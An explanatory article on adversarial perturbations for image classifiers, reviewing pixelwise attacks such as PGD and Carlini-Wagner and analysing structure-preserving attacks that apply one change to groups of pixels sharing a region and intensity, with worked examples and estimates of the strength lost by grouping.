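# Structure-preserving adversarial perturbations: changing image pixels in groups that share a region and a similar intensity

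## How pixelwise attacks work and why their size is limited

An adversarial perturbation is a deliberate change to an input that makes a machine-learning model give a wrong answer without changing a person's answer. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign labels to pictures. In the field's standard example, which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reproduces, a classifier labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After each pixel value changes by less than two brightness levels out of 255, the classifier labels the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though a person still sees the same panda. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the method behind such examples to 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues and, independently, Biggio and colleagues used gradients to search for them.

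Most attacks since then are pixelwise, meaning the attacker may change each pixel value independently, within a size limit. A smaller family of attacks sorts pixels into groups by position, intensity or colour and applies the same change to every pixel in a group, producing a tied perturbation. The reasons for grouping pixels come from how pixelwise attacks work and from a weakness in the size limit that researchers put on them.

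### Images, losses and gradients

A classifier receives an image as an array of numbers. A grey picture has one number per pixel, from 0 for black to 255 for white, and a colour picture has three, for red, green and blue. A colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels, the input size of the widely used Inception v3 network, therefore has 268,203 numbers. Researchers often divide these numbers by 255, so a change of 8 becomes a change of 8/255.

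In the notation of *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), the classifier is a function F that takes an image x and returns F(x), a list with one number per class. The second-to-last layer produces raw scores called logits. Softmax, the final step, turns these into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities, and the class with the largest number becomes the label. The function also depends on the network's weights, which are set during training and stay fixed during an attack.

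A loss is a number that measures how wrong the output is. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and 2.3 when it is 10%. An attacker changes the image's pixels to raise the same loss that training lowers by changing the weights.

The gradient tells the attacker which way to change them. It holds one entry for every pixel value, and the entry gives the rise in the loss per unit of increase in that value. For small changes the effects roughly add up, so a change δ₁ to the first value, δ₂ to the second and so on raises the loss by about

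g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ,

where the g's are the gradient entries. If no value may move by more than ε, the sum is largest when every value moves by the full ε in the direction of its own entry's sign. The rise is then ε times the sum of the sizes of all the entries. This is why invisible changes can do so much. Suppose the average entry is as small as 0.00001: moving 268,203 values by 2 each would still add about 5 to the loss, enough to take the correct class from 90% to below 1%.

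### Norms and budgets

Three norms are commonly used to measure the size of a perturbation. If the three pixels of a greyscale image change from 100, 150 and 200 to 103, 146 and 200, the changes are +3, −4 and 0.

- The L-infinity norm is the largest single change, here 4.
- The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, √(9 + 16 + 0) = 5.
- The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, 3 + 4 + 0 = 7.

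A limit on the L-infinity norm works as a budget for each value, with no limit on how many values the attacker changes.

Brightening the original three pixels by 4 each gives 104, 154 and 204. The L-infinity norm of the change is 4 again, but the L2 norm rises to about 6.9 and the L1 norm to 12. This even brightening is larger than the first change by two of the three measures, but it keeps both differences between neighbours at 50, while the first change made them 43 and 54.

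Some limit is necessary because the attacker could otherwise replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon, and the label "gibbon" would be correct. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that an attacker who can change each value by more than half the range can turn every picture into the same flat grey, which no classifier could label. The paper limited the change to each value to 8 out of 255 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and to 0.3 of the range (about 77 out of 255) on the handwritten digits of MNIST.

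### Projected gradient descent and the Carlini-Wagner attack

The fast gradient sign method applies the rule above once: every value moves by the full budget in the direction of its gradient sign. Its flaw is that the gradient describes the loss only close to the original image, and the signs may change along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes shorter steps and looks again after each one:

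1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every value by a fixed step in the direction of its gradient sign.
4. Bring back to the edge of the budget any value that has gone past it, and keep every value between 0 and 255. This is the projection.
5. Return to the second step until the planned number of steps is complete.

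Suppose we attack the three-pixel picture with a budget of 4 and a step of 3, and the first gradient signs are plus, minus, plus. The pixel values become 103, 147 and 203. If the next signs are plus, minus, minus, the second step gives 106, 144 and 200, and the projection moves the first two values back to 104 and 146 to keep them within the budget.

Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 2 for training on CIFAR-10 and twenty for their hardest test there. To check whether PGD misses much, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of five images in each dataset. The final losses clustered tightly without outliers, although the perturbed images lay far apart. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The evidence was empirical and not a proof, but it helped make PGD the standard benchmark.

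The Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack minimises the size of the change plus a penalty that stays above zero while any class has a higher logit than the target class. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* notes that it is generally stronger than the one-step method but needs more computation. Because the common L2 version sets no fixed limit on the size of the change, researchers report that size along with the success rate.

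### What the attacker can see

Both attacks need gradients, so they require a white-box setting, in which the attacker can see the model's weights. Few real attackers have this access, but researchers study the setting because it shows how a model performs against a worst-case attacker.

In a black-box setting, the attacker's two main options are to query the model or to transfer an attack from a substitute model. If the model returns confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient from how the scores change with the image. If it returns only a label, the attacker can search along the boundary where the label changes. According to NIST, recent methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains the substitute, uses a white-box attack on it to create an adversarial image, and tries that image on the target. This often works, apparently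 because different models learn partly overlapping boundaries between classes.

Attacks are weaker, however, when the images are built on a different network from the one being attacked. Mądry and colleagues used seven-step PGD against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that had 87.3% accuracy without any attack. Its accuracy fell to 50.0% on images built on the network itself, to 64.2% on images built on an independently trained copy, and only to 86.0% on images built on a copy with ordinary training. An attacker who must rely on transfer therefore wants a bigger budget, which makes the changes easier to see. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020) start from this problem in *Perception Improvement for Free*. They note that white-box changes can be so small that their look hardly matters, whereas successful black-box attacks often leave artefacts that a viewer spots at once.

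(Criminals may not bother with any of this. NIST cites a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages in which the attackers had cropped, masked or blurred their images, with no optimisation at all.)

### Two defences built around the limit

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked images with their correct labels. For each batch of training images, the developer runs PGD against the current weights, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. Mądry and colleagues write this as a minimum over a maximum, seeking the weights that make the worst loss within the budget as low as possible on average. Their wide CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% accuracy on unmodified images with ordinary training but 87.3% with adversarial training, and twenty-step PGD still cut the latter to 45.8%. These results are from 2017, and their order matters more than the exact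 figures. The protection is also specific to the set of changes used in training. On MNIST, accuracy dropped sharply soon after the attack exceeded the training budget of 0.3.

Randomised smoothing is applied when an image is classified. The defender makes many copies of the image, adds fresh random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common label. A small change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so a label with a large lead remains the most common. The defender can prove, for only some of the test images, that no change below a certain L2 size will alter the result. The noise also lowers accuracy on clean images.

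Both defences rely on the norm to define which changes they cover, so neither gives any assurance against a change that exceeds the limit but looks harmless to a person.

### Where size and appearance part

The limit is a proxy for whether a person sees the same thing, and few people in the field claim that it is a good one. Carlini and Wagner say that no distance measure matches human perception perfectly. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) goes further and calls closeness in these norms neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. Counterexamples of both kinds are easy to find, and *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives several: rotating a photograph slightly produces a large norm but a barely noticeable change, while removing one important edge produces a small norm but can change what a person sees.

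In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tested whether the L2 norm tracks perception. They recruited 68 people, kept the 42 who passed their attention checks, and showed them photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat. Each person used the arrow keys to strengthen a perturbation until it became just noticeable. If the L2 norm tracked perception, every kind of perturbation of the same photograph would become noticeable at about the same L2 size. For the macaw, PGD noise became noticeable at a median L2 size of about 1,049. A second perturbation, which moved every value by the same amount, dark values up and bright values down, became noticeable only at about 4,402. Spread over all 268,203 values, these sizes correspond to a typical change of about 2 levels per value for the noise and 8.5 for the second perturbation.

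The even shift is in effect a tied perturbation with two groups, one dark and one bright, though Sen and colleagues did not design it as one. So people tolerated roughly four times as much change when it was tied, at least on this photograph. Nobody checked whether the tied change would fool a classifier.

In the same experiment, an even change to a central square of the panda picture became noticeable at a median of 6 levels, while a change to the entire picture went unnoticed up to 9.5, even though it altered about nine times as many values. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square stood out against the black-and-white animal. If so, a tied change is hard to notice only where the borders of its groups follow borders already in the picture.

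Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, offer an explanation for why larger changes are tolerated when pixels change together. Independent changes to each pixel soon look like noise, so they must stay small. If every pixel of one colour changes to the same new colour, the outlines and shading survive. One can darken a whole photograph considerably before anyone remarks on it, because it looks like different lighting.

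Wang and colleagues also blame the identical, independent limit on each pixel, but they vary the limit, allowing more change where texture hides it. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Structure Matters*, tie together the changes to pixels that lie in the same part of the image and have similar values. They show an elephant photograph with random changes and with tied changes, both up to 20/255, and the tied version looks cleaner. However, this is only one picture, and it compares tied changes with random noise rather than with the output of PGD.

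Peng and colleagues also allow a viewer to notice that the image differs from the original, so long as it still looks like an ordinary picture of the same thing. This standard, naturalness, is looser than the one Sen and colleagues tested. The other outcome is attack strength, which is how far the classifier's accuracy falls, on the model under attack and on others. An attack that ties pixels together can't follow each pixel's own gradient sign, so it has fewer options than a pixelwise attack with the same budget. But it may be able to use a larger budget while looking equally natural, and a comparison that holds only the budget fixed would miss that.

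## How pixels are grouped and changed together

The choice of groups affects how natural a tied perturbation looks and how much freedom the attacker has. Peng and colleagues offer a general way of forming groups in their Structure-Preserving Attack (SPA). A structure is a continuous part of the picture that a person would recognise as an object or as background. In their elephant photograph, the structures are the elephant, the cloud, the sky, the road and the meadow. Such parts are hard to find reliably, so SPA groups pixels by value instead, which is easy to do and is a reasonable substitute because the pixels of one object often have similar values.

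### Structure patterns and the table of changes

The attacker first splits the image into S regions that do not overlap. Within each region, they split the range of pixel values into V intensity bands, such as 0 to 127 and 128 to 255. The limits of the bands may differ between regions. A structure pattern is the set of pixels that lie in one region and one band. There are S × V patterns, some possibly empty, and every pixel belongs to exactly one.

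Each position is one colour channel of one pixel, so a pixel's red, green and blue values count as three positions. The attacker may put them in three different regions.

The definition doesn't require the pixels in a pattern to touch. Peng and colleagues describe them as close together, but how close they are depends entirely on the regions. If one region covers the whole picture, a white cup in one corner and a white cloud in another fall into the same pattern.

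A table with S rows and V columns holds one change for each pattern. Peng and colleagues call it the meta-perturbation and write it as η. To turn the table into a perturbation, they give each pattern a binary mask b(s, v), which is an array of the same shape as the image with a 1 at every pixel of the pattern and a 0 everywhere else. They multiply each mask by its entry in the table and add up the results:

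pert(x, η) = Σ η(s, v) · b(s, v),

where the sum runs over every region s and band v. Because the masks do not overlap, each pixel receives exactly one entry.

Take a grey image of 4 by 4 pixels, with its left and right halves as the two regions and with two bands in each. Suppose the table holds these changes:

| | Values 0 to 127 | Values 128 to 255 |
|---|---|---|
| Left half | +12 | −8 |
| Right half | +6 | −10 |

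The image then changes as follows, with a bar between the halves:

```
      before                  after
 60   64 | 200  204      72   76 | 190  194
127  128 | 196  136     139  120 | 186  126
 90  150 | 208  120     102  142 | 198  126
 96  154 |  40   44     108  146 |  46   50
```

The mask for the dark pixels on the left has five 1s, covering the whole first column and the pixel with value 64 at the top of the second. The attacker adds 12 to all five pixels, so the differences among them stay the same. For example, 90 and 96 become 102 and 108. The attacker changes sixteen pixels in total by choosing only four numbers.

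The largest change to any pixel is 12, which is also the largest entry in the table, so a limit on the largest entry is also a limit on the largest pixel change. This equivalence holds only for the L-infinity norm. In the L2 norm, each entry counts once for every pixel in its group, as in the formula that *SPARC* (Ho, Nguyen and Le, 2026) gives for an attack on groups of neighbouring pixels. The four entries have an L2 norm of about 18.5, but the perturbation they produce has an L2 norm of about 39.

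### The algorithm

SPA looks for a separate table for each image. The aim is the highest cross-entropy loss within the budget δ, and the method is projected gradient descent with one alteration. The main part of the published algorithm has eight lines:

1. Set every entry of η to zero.
2. Start a loop of K rounds.
3. Build the perturbation ε = pert(x, η) from the current table.
4. Compute the classifier's loss on x + ε.
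5. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the entries of the table.
6. Add a fixed step σ to every entry with a positive gradient, and subtract σ from every entry with a negative one.
7. Clip the table: any entry above δ becomes δ, and any entry below −δ becomes −δ.
8. End the round, and go back to line 3 until all K rounds are complete.

The remaining lines define the function pert, which goes through the image value by value, finds each value's region and band, and copies the matching entry into ε. It always takes the band from the original image, so a pixel stays in its group even if its new value falls in another band.

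Line 5 contains the alteration. Ordinary PGD computes a gradient entry for each pixel value, whereas SPA computes one for each entry of the table. If an entry rises by one unit, every pixel in its pattern rises by one unit, so the effect on the loss is the sum of the effects of those pixels:

∂L/∂η(s, v) = sum of gᵢ over all pixels i in the pattern (s, v),

where gᵢ is the pixel's own gradient entry. Suppose the five dark pixels on the left have gradient entries of 0.03, −0.01, 0.02, −0.02 and 0.01. The sum is 0.03, so line 6 raises all five, including the two that a pixelwise attack would lower. For each unit of change the loss rises by about 0.03, against 0.09 if every pixel followed its own sign.

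For CIFAR-10, Peng and colleagues ran 20 rounds with a step of 2 and a budget of 20, so an entry starting at zero reaches the budget after ten steps in one direction. For MNIST, they ran 40 rounds with a step of 0.01 and a budget of 0.4 of the range, so an entry reaches the budget only if all 40 steps go the same way. Both budgets are larger than usual for PGD. Peng and colleagues add that the same table could be used in most other attacks, including Carlini and Wagner's, because only the list of numbers to optimise changes.

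The algorithm as printed doesn't keep pixel values between 0 and 255. An image file can't store a value of 262, so in practice an attacker has to clip values to that range. Pixels in the same group can then change by different amounts near the ends of the range. With a change of +12, both 247 and 252 become 255, and the difference between them disappears.

### From single pixels to a single shift

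The choice of S and V determines how finely SPA groups pixel values. If every pixel value is its own region with a single band, each pattern contains one value and SPA becomes a pixelwise attack. If each colour channel is a region with a single band, the table has only three numbers: one added to all the red values, one to all the green values and one to all the blue values. Peng and colleagues treat an existing attack that shifts the hue and saturation of a whole picture by random amounts as a case of this.

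Between these extremes lies the case in which each band contains one grey level. This was the original definition of a structure pattern. Peng, Zheng and Zhang (2018), in *Structure-Preserving Transformation*, defined it as the set of all pixels in an image with the same grey level. Their attack, SPT, sets the new levels differently from SPA. It takes a pixel value x between 0 and 1 and computes

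sigmoid(w₁x^γ₁ + w₂x^γ₂ + …),

where the sigmoid is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Peng and colleagues picked the exponents γ by hand and trained about ten weights w. One set of weights serves every image, and no budget limits the change to a pixel, although a penalty on large weights discourages drastic ones.

For a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, the size used in CIFAR-10, the number of free choices varies as follows:

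| Grouping | Regions | Bands in each | Entries in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value per group (pixelwise) | 3,072 | 1 | 3,072 |
| SPA's CIFAR-10 setting | 3 | 255 | 765 |
| Two bands in each channel | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| One shift for each channel | 3 | 1 | 3 |

SPA's setting on CIFAR-10 is much closer to the 2018 definition than the term "regions" suggests. Peng and colleagues used the red, green and blue channels as the three regions. Each channel has 256 levels and they used 255 equal bands, so nearly every band contained just one level. On the grey digits of MNIST, they divided only the range of values, not the picture. When they later varied the number of bands, they kept the three channels as the regions.

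The definition groups pixels by position as well as intensity, but the CIFAR-10 experiments grouped them only by intensity. A blue value of 180 in the sky and a blue value of 180 on a car received the same change. In effect, each channel had a lookup table from old values to new ones. Together, the three tables made a restricted colour map, in which the new red value, for example, depends only on the old red value. The experiments therefore provide evidence about grouping by intensity, but they can't show whether smaller regions would make the images look better or the attack weaker.

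The images in these experiments were also small. One channel of a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 values, so 255 equally full intensity bands would hold about four values each. In a 299 by 299 pixel photograph, each band would hold about 350. Requiring the values in a band to change together is therefore a much tighter constraint on larger images, and SPA's results may not carry over to them.

### Finding regions

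The simplest regions are fixed tiles, placed without regard to what is in the picture. *Superpixel Attack* (Oe, Yamamura and colleagues, 2023) describes three black-box attacks that change pixels in tiles. One divides the image into equal squares, another picks squares at random places, and a third uses rectangles that divide the image into equal horizontal sections. Tiles need no computation, but their edges run straight through objects, and such an edge may have made the central square noticeable in Sen and colleagues' panda picture.

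Superpixels, which are small regions of neighbouring pixels with similar colour, follow the picture more closely. The most popular way of finding them is SLIC, short for simple linear iterative clustering. Achanta, Shaji and colleagues (2011) describe the algorithm in *SLIC Superpixels Compared to State-of-the-art Superpixel Methods*. The user asks for k superpixels in an image of N pixels, and the algorithm places k centres on a regular grid with a spacing of r = √(N/k). It moves each centre to the point in its 3 by 3 neighbourhood where the colour changes least, so that none starts on an edge. Then it assigns every pixel to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average colour and position of its pixels, and repeats. Ten rounds are enough for most images. To save time, the algorithm compares each pixel only with nearby centres, usually fewer than eight.

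"Nearest" combines colour and position:

D = √( d_c² + m² · (d_s / r)² ).

Here d_s is the distance in pixels and d_c is the distance between the colours in CIELAB, a colour space in which small distances roughly match how different two colours look. The weight m sets how much position counts relative to colour.

In an image of 300 by 300 pixels with 100 superpixels, the spacing is 30 pixels. Suppose one pixel lies 15 pixels from centre A, with a colour distance of 12, and 20 pixels from centre B, with a colour distance of 3. At m = 10, its combined distance is 13 to A and about 7.3 to B, so it joins B, whose colour is closer to its own. At m = 40, the distances are about 23.3 and 26.8, so it joins A, which is nearer in the image. A small m therefore gives ragged superpixels that closely follow the borders in the picture. Increasing m makes them more compact, but they may then cut across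 those borders. Achanta and colleagues recommend values from 1 to 40 and use 10 by default.

Versions of the formula differ. In their 2010 technical report, *SLIC Superpixels*, Achanta, Shaji and colleagues added the colour distance to the position distance, weighting position by m/r, with m between 1 and 20. Oe and colleagues also use a sum, with a weight α on position. When they raised α to 1,000, the superpixels became equal squares, so SLIC reduces to fixed tiles when colour no longer affects the grouping.

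Clustering can leave a few pixels disconnected from the rest of their superpixel. SLIC finishes by reassigning these pixels to a neighbouring superpixel, so that every superpixel is a connected patch. The pixels in an intensity band, however, may not be connected.

Achanta and colleagues tested how well the borders fit by comparing them with outlines that people had drawn on 300 photographs. With about 500 superpixels per photograph, 82% of the drawn edges lay within two pixels of a superpixel border. The other 18% had no border that close, so a single superpixel can spill from one object into the next. This measure does not count superpixel borders where no edge was drawn, which may matter more for an attack. SLIC divides even a clear sky into patches of roughly equal size, and if an attack raises one patch by 8 levels and lowers its neighbour by 8, a step of 16 levels appears between them.

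Several attacks apply the same change to every pixel in a superpixel. *Robust Superpixel-Guided Attentional Adversarial Attack* (Dong, Han and colleagues, 2020) does this only in the salient parts of the picture and leaves the rest alone. Ho and colleagues find the superpixels with QuickShift, an older algorithm in which a threshold controls how coarse the division is and the user can't set the number of superpixels. Oe and colleagues give each superpixel a separate change in each colour channel. They start with a few large superpixels and move on to more and smaller ones, so pixels that changed together at an early step may change separately later and differ in the finished perturbation.

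Object segmentation would go further by making each whole object a region, using outlines drawn by a person or another model. This comes closest to the elephant, sky and meadow that Peng and colleagues had in mind, and it would avoid seams across a clear sky. However, people disagree about where objects end, which is why the collection that Achanta and colleagues used has about ten sets of outlines for each photograph. A picture with five objects would also give the attacker only five numbers to adjust. Dividing each object into ten intensity bands would raise this to fifty, but none of the attacks above does this.

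### Whether the structure survives

Peng and colleagues argue that changing all the pixels in a pattern together preserves an image's structure regardless of any limit on the size of the change, and they use this to justify a larger budget. This is true within a single pattern, because every pixel changes by the same amount and the differences between them stay the same, except where values would go beyond the ends of the intensity scale. But it does not preserve the differences between pixels in separate patterns.

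The 4 by 4 image shows how this grouping can create a false edge. In its left half, values up to 127 gain 12 and values from 128 lose 8. The neighbouring pixels 127 and 128 become 139 and 120, so a difference of 1, too small to see, becomes an edge of 19 in the opposite direction. On a smoothly shaded wall, values rising through 126, 127, 128 and 129 would become 138, 139, 120 and 121, with a visible false contour where the shading crosses from one band to the other.

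The right half shows two bands merging. Two neighbouring pixels, with values 136 and 120, lie in different bands. The brighter band loses 10 and the darker one gains 6, so both pixels end up at 126 and the edge of 16 between them disappears. If that edge outlined a faint object, the object disappears too.

For any two pixels in different patterns, the new difference is the old one plus the difference between their two table entries. With a budget of 20, the entries can differ by up to 40, so an attack can erase or reverse any edge of less than 40 levels. For a pixelwise attack with a budget of 8, the corresponding limit is 16 levels. Wide bands protect the differences inside them, but in the CIFAR-10 setting almost every level has its own band, so hardly any differences within a channel are protected. For example, 127 may change to 147 while 128 changes to 108. Grouping still guarantees that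 equal values in a channel stay equal.

The changed image can have different structure patterns from the original. In the example, the pixel that was 127 is now in the bright band and its neighbour is in the dark one, so sorting the new image by the same rule would produce different groups.

SPA's images do not necessarily look bad. Neighbouring levels often belong to the same surface, and their gradients may well have the same sign, in which case the levels move together anyway. But the algorithm has no term that encourages them to do so, and Peng and colleagues did not count how many edges their attack reversed or erased.

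In their 2018 paper, Peng and colleagues came closer to a safeguard by calling SPT's map "typically injective", meaning that different grey levels usually stay different. An injective map cannot merge grey levels, but SPT's formula does not guarantee injectivity. With weights of 4 on x and −4 on x², a dark grey of 0.25 and a light grey of 0.75 both give 0.75 before the sigmoid, so their outputs are identical. Even injectivity would not be enough to preserve structure, because a lookup table that swaps levels 100 and 140 and leaves the others unchanged is also injective.

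A monotone map, in which a brighter value always stays brighter, preserves the order of the levels. *Topographic Maps and Local Contrast Changes in Natural Images* (Caselles, Coll and Morel, 1999) describes an image by its level sets, each containing all the pixels at or above some value. The full collection is enough to rebuild the image. Applying the same continuous increasing function to every value leaves the collection of level sets and their outlines unchanged, and alters only the value attached to each outline.

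Caselles and colleagues had shadows and camera sensors in mind. In their simple model of a shadow, points of equal grey on one surface stay equal to each other after the shadow falls. The 2018 definition of a structure pattern has the same requirement, but the shadow model adds that the order of the grey levels never reverses. They also warn that human vision is sensitive to contrast and that people may see different objects when it changes. An image can therefore keep every outline and still look different.

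When the changes in SPA's table are whole numbers, neighbouring intensity levels keep their order only if the entries never decrease from one band to the next brighter one. The pair +12 and −8 breaks this rule. The pair −8 and +12 obeys it, but turns 127 and 128 into 119 and 140, creating a false edge of 21 where the original difference was 1.

A map must therefore be smooth as well as monotone, so that nearby levels receive nearly equal changes. Both properties hold if the changes to any two levels differ by at most half the distance between the levels. The difference between any two levels then stays between 0.5 and 1.5 times its original size, so no edge reverses or vanishes, and no weak edge becomes strong. This rule still allows large changes, since two levels 80 apart may each move by 20 in opposite directions. Wide bands that each receive one constant change break the rule unless all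 the changes are equal, because the levels on either side of a band's boundary are only 1 apart. Some attacks that use colour maps build in this kind of smoothness.

The borders between regions need their own rule, because maps that preserve the order of intensities within each region can reverse it across a border. For example, if every value in the left half of a picture gains 12 and every value in the right half loses 10, both maps are smooth and monotone, but a 100 on the left of the border and a 110 on the right become 112 and 100. Caselles and colleagues allow the contrast to change differently in different parts of an image, but their parts are connected pieces of its level sets, which follow outlines already in the picture. Tiles do not follow these outlines, and superpixels do so only partly.

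An attacker could fade the change gradually from one region into the next, but the pixels near a border would then not share exactly the same change, and SPA's table requires that they do. Peng and colleagues started from the looser idea that the pixels of a pattern should change by a similar amount, and required the same amount only to simplify the implementation.

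## What grouping costs and gains in theory

At equal budgets, the best tied attack is at most as strong as the best pixelwise attack, because a pixelwise attacker can also give several pixels the same change. Making up for any lost strength requires a larger budget, and how much larger depends on how closely the gradients within each group agree.

### The cost for a linear loss

Suppose the loss is linear over the range of changes the attacker may make, so that each pixel's gradient entry gᵢ stays the same throughout. Let d be the budget. A pixelwise attack that follows every gradient sign then raises the loss by

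d · Σ |gᵢ|.

A tied attack can follow only the sign of each group's total gradient, so it raises the loss by

d · Σ |g(G)|,

where g(G) is the sum of the gradient entries in group G, and the outer sum runs over all groups.

Suppose six pixels form two groups, with gradients (3, −1, 2) and (−2, −1, 1). The absolute values of the gradients add up to 10, so the pixelwise attack gains 10d. The group totals are 4 and −2, so the tied attack gains 6d and needs a budget about 1.67 times as large (10/6) to match the pixelwise attack. The tied attack gains 4d less because two pixels, the −1 in the first group and the 1 in the second, move against their own gradients.

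If all the gradients in a group have the same sign, none of them cancel, so grouping loses nothing, however large the group. A group whose gradients add up to zero contributes nothing at any budget.

The number of groups therefore doesn't determine how much strength an attack loses. An attacker could put every pixel with a positive gradient in one group and every pixel with a negative gradient in another. The attacker would then have only two numbers to choose, and the attack would keep its full strength, but it would be the fast gradient sign method, with all its visible noise. SPA and the superpixel attacks form their groups from the picture, so they lose strength wherever a group contains both positive and negative gradients.

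### Gradients that agree only by chance

As a baseline, suppose the gradients of the n pixels in a group are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. The average absolute value of one gradient is then s√(2/π), or about 0.8s. The sum of the n gradients is also Gaussian, with standard deviation s√n, so its average absolute value is √n times that of a single gradient. The strength of a pixelwise attack depends instead on the sum of the absolute values, which is on average n times that of a single gradient. The tied attack therefore has 1/√n of the pixelwise attack's strength and needs √n times the budget to match it.

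This gives a rough estimate for SPA that does not come from Peng and colleagues. It assumes independent Gaussian gradients, equal numbers of pixels in each band, a loss that stays linear across the whole budget, and no clipping at 0 or 255.

SPA's bands on CIFAR-10 hold about four values each, or more if the picture leaves some levels unused. Changing values in groups of four halves the attack's strength, so it needs twice the budget to match a pixelwise attack. SPA used a budget of 20 levels, 2.5 times PGD's 8. By this estimate, its gain equals that of a pixelwise attack with a budget of 10, slightly more than PGD's.

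The result is very different for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The average band holds about 197 values, and the tied attack keeps about 7% of the pixelwise attack's strength. To match a pixelwise budget of 8, it would need a budget of about 112 levels, nearly half the range. With a budget of 20, it would gain no more than a pixelwise attack with a budget of 1.4.

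SPA's small lead on CIFAR-10 could disappear under other assumptions. Four gradients of equal size with random signs keep only 37.5% of the strength on average, so SPA would need a budget of about 21. With the Laplace distribution, which produces more very small and very large values than the Gaussian, four gradients keep about 55%, and a budget under 15 would be enough. Uneven bands keep less strength than even ones. Three bands of one value and one of thirteen keep 41%, whereas four bands of four keep 50%. The loss is also not really linear over 20 levels.

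Peng and colleagues describe the same trade-off in words. They call the number of values an attacker can set independently "space flexibility" and the distance each value may move "distortion flexibility". For independent gradients in a picture of fixed size, the gain is proportional to the budget times the square root of the number of groups, so doubling the budget increases the gain as much as quadrupling the number of groups. This fits their test results. They varied both kinds of flexibility and concluded that distortion flexibility matters more. They attribute this to large changes moving the image away from the kind of data the model learned from. The linear calculation doesn't depend on that effect, but doesn't rule it out.

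### The same cost in the L2 norm

If the budget limits the L2 norm, the best pixelwise attack changes each value in proportion to its gradient, and the gain is d times the L2 norm of the gradient. The best tied attack first replaces each gradient entry with the average of its group, then changes each value in proportion to that average. Averaging projects the gradient onto the set of changes that are constant within each group, so the gain is d times the L2 norm of the projection.

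In the six-pixel example, the group averages are 4/3 and −2/3. The full gradient has an L2 norm of about 4.47 and the averaged one about 2.58, so the tied attack has 58% of the untied attack's strength at the same L2 size and needs 1.73 times the L2 size to match it. For independent gradients and equal groups of n pixels, the fraction of strength kept is again about 1/√n.

Under these assumptions, the tolerance that Sen and colleagues measured on their macaw photograph, a factor of about four, would offset the strength lost by using groups of about 16 independent gradients. But their perturbation had only two groups for 268,203 values, so it would keep about 0.3% of the strength. An attack could benefit from that tolerance only if the groups were much smaller or the gradients agreed much better than chance.

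### Whether neighbouring gradients agree

The share kept in the L2 norm is also the cosine similarity between the gradient and its averaged version. This similarity is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, measured it while looking for ways to reduce the number of queries in black-box attacks. They took 5,000 ImageNet photographs and averaged each one's gradient over square tiles of various sizes. The similarity stayed "relatively high" even for large tiles. If pixels' gradients were independent, a tile 10 pixels wide would give a similarity of only about 0.1. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that nearby pixels tend to have similar gradients, just as they tend to have similar colours.

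This agreement may hold only between nearby pixels. Roth, Nowozin and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Training through Structured Gradient Regularization*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 without any defence, computed adversarial perturbations for every test image, and measured how strongly the changes to two pixels varied together. For PGD, the fast gradient sign method and DeepFool (an attack that looks for the nearest class boundary), this covariance fell rapidly with the distance between the pixels, much faster than the covariance of pixel values in the images themselves.

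The two findings are compatible, because even a weak correlation helps a large group. If every pair of Gaussian gradients in a group has the same correlation r, the tied attack keeps

√( (1 + (n − 1)r) / n )

of the strength. For independent gradients this is 1/√n, but when r is above zero the share never falls below √r, however large the group. The table gives the budget, in levels, that a tied attack needs to match a pixelwise budget of 8:

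| Pixels per group | r = 0 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 15 | 14 |
| 16 | 32 | 24 | 20 |
| 197 | 112 | 34 | 25 |

With a correlation of 0.1, one gradient accounts for only 1% of the variation in another, but for groups of 197 pixels this correlation cuts the required budget from 112 levels to 25. The estimate for large pictures therefore depends almost entirely on the correlation, which is easy to overlook when it is this weak.

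These measurements are more relevant to tiles and superpixels than to SPA. SPA's groups on CIFAR-10 ignored position, so agreement between neighbours helps only when pixels of the same intensity level lie close together. Ilyas and colleagues grouped pixels by position, and Roth and colleagues compared them by distance. Neither team checked whether pixels of equal intensity have similar gradients.

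Agreement also depends on the network. Most image classifiers use an activation function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) replaced ReLU with versions that smooth its sharp corner by varying amounts. They trained otherwise identical networks on Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and Imagenette (a small subset of ImageNet), with ten runs for each dataset. The closer the function was to ordinary ReLU, the grainier the gradients were on average. Grouping could therefore weaken an attack more against one network than against another, even with the same picture and the same groups, though Mehrpanah and colleagues were studying ways to explain a network's decisions and ran no attacks.

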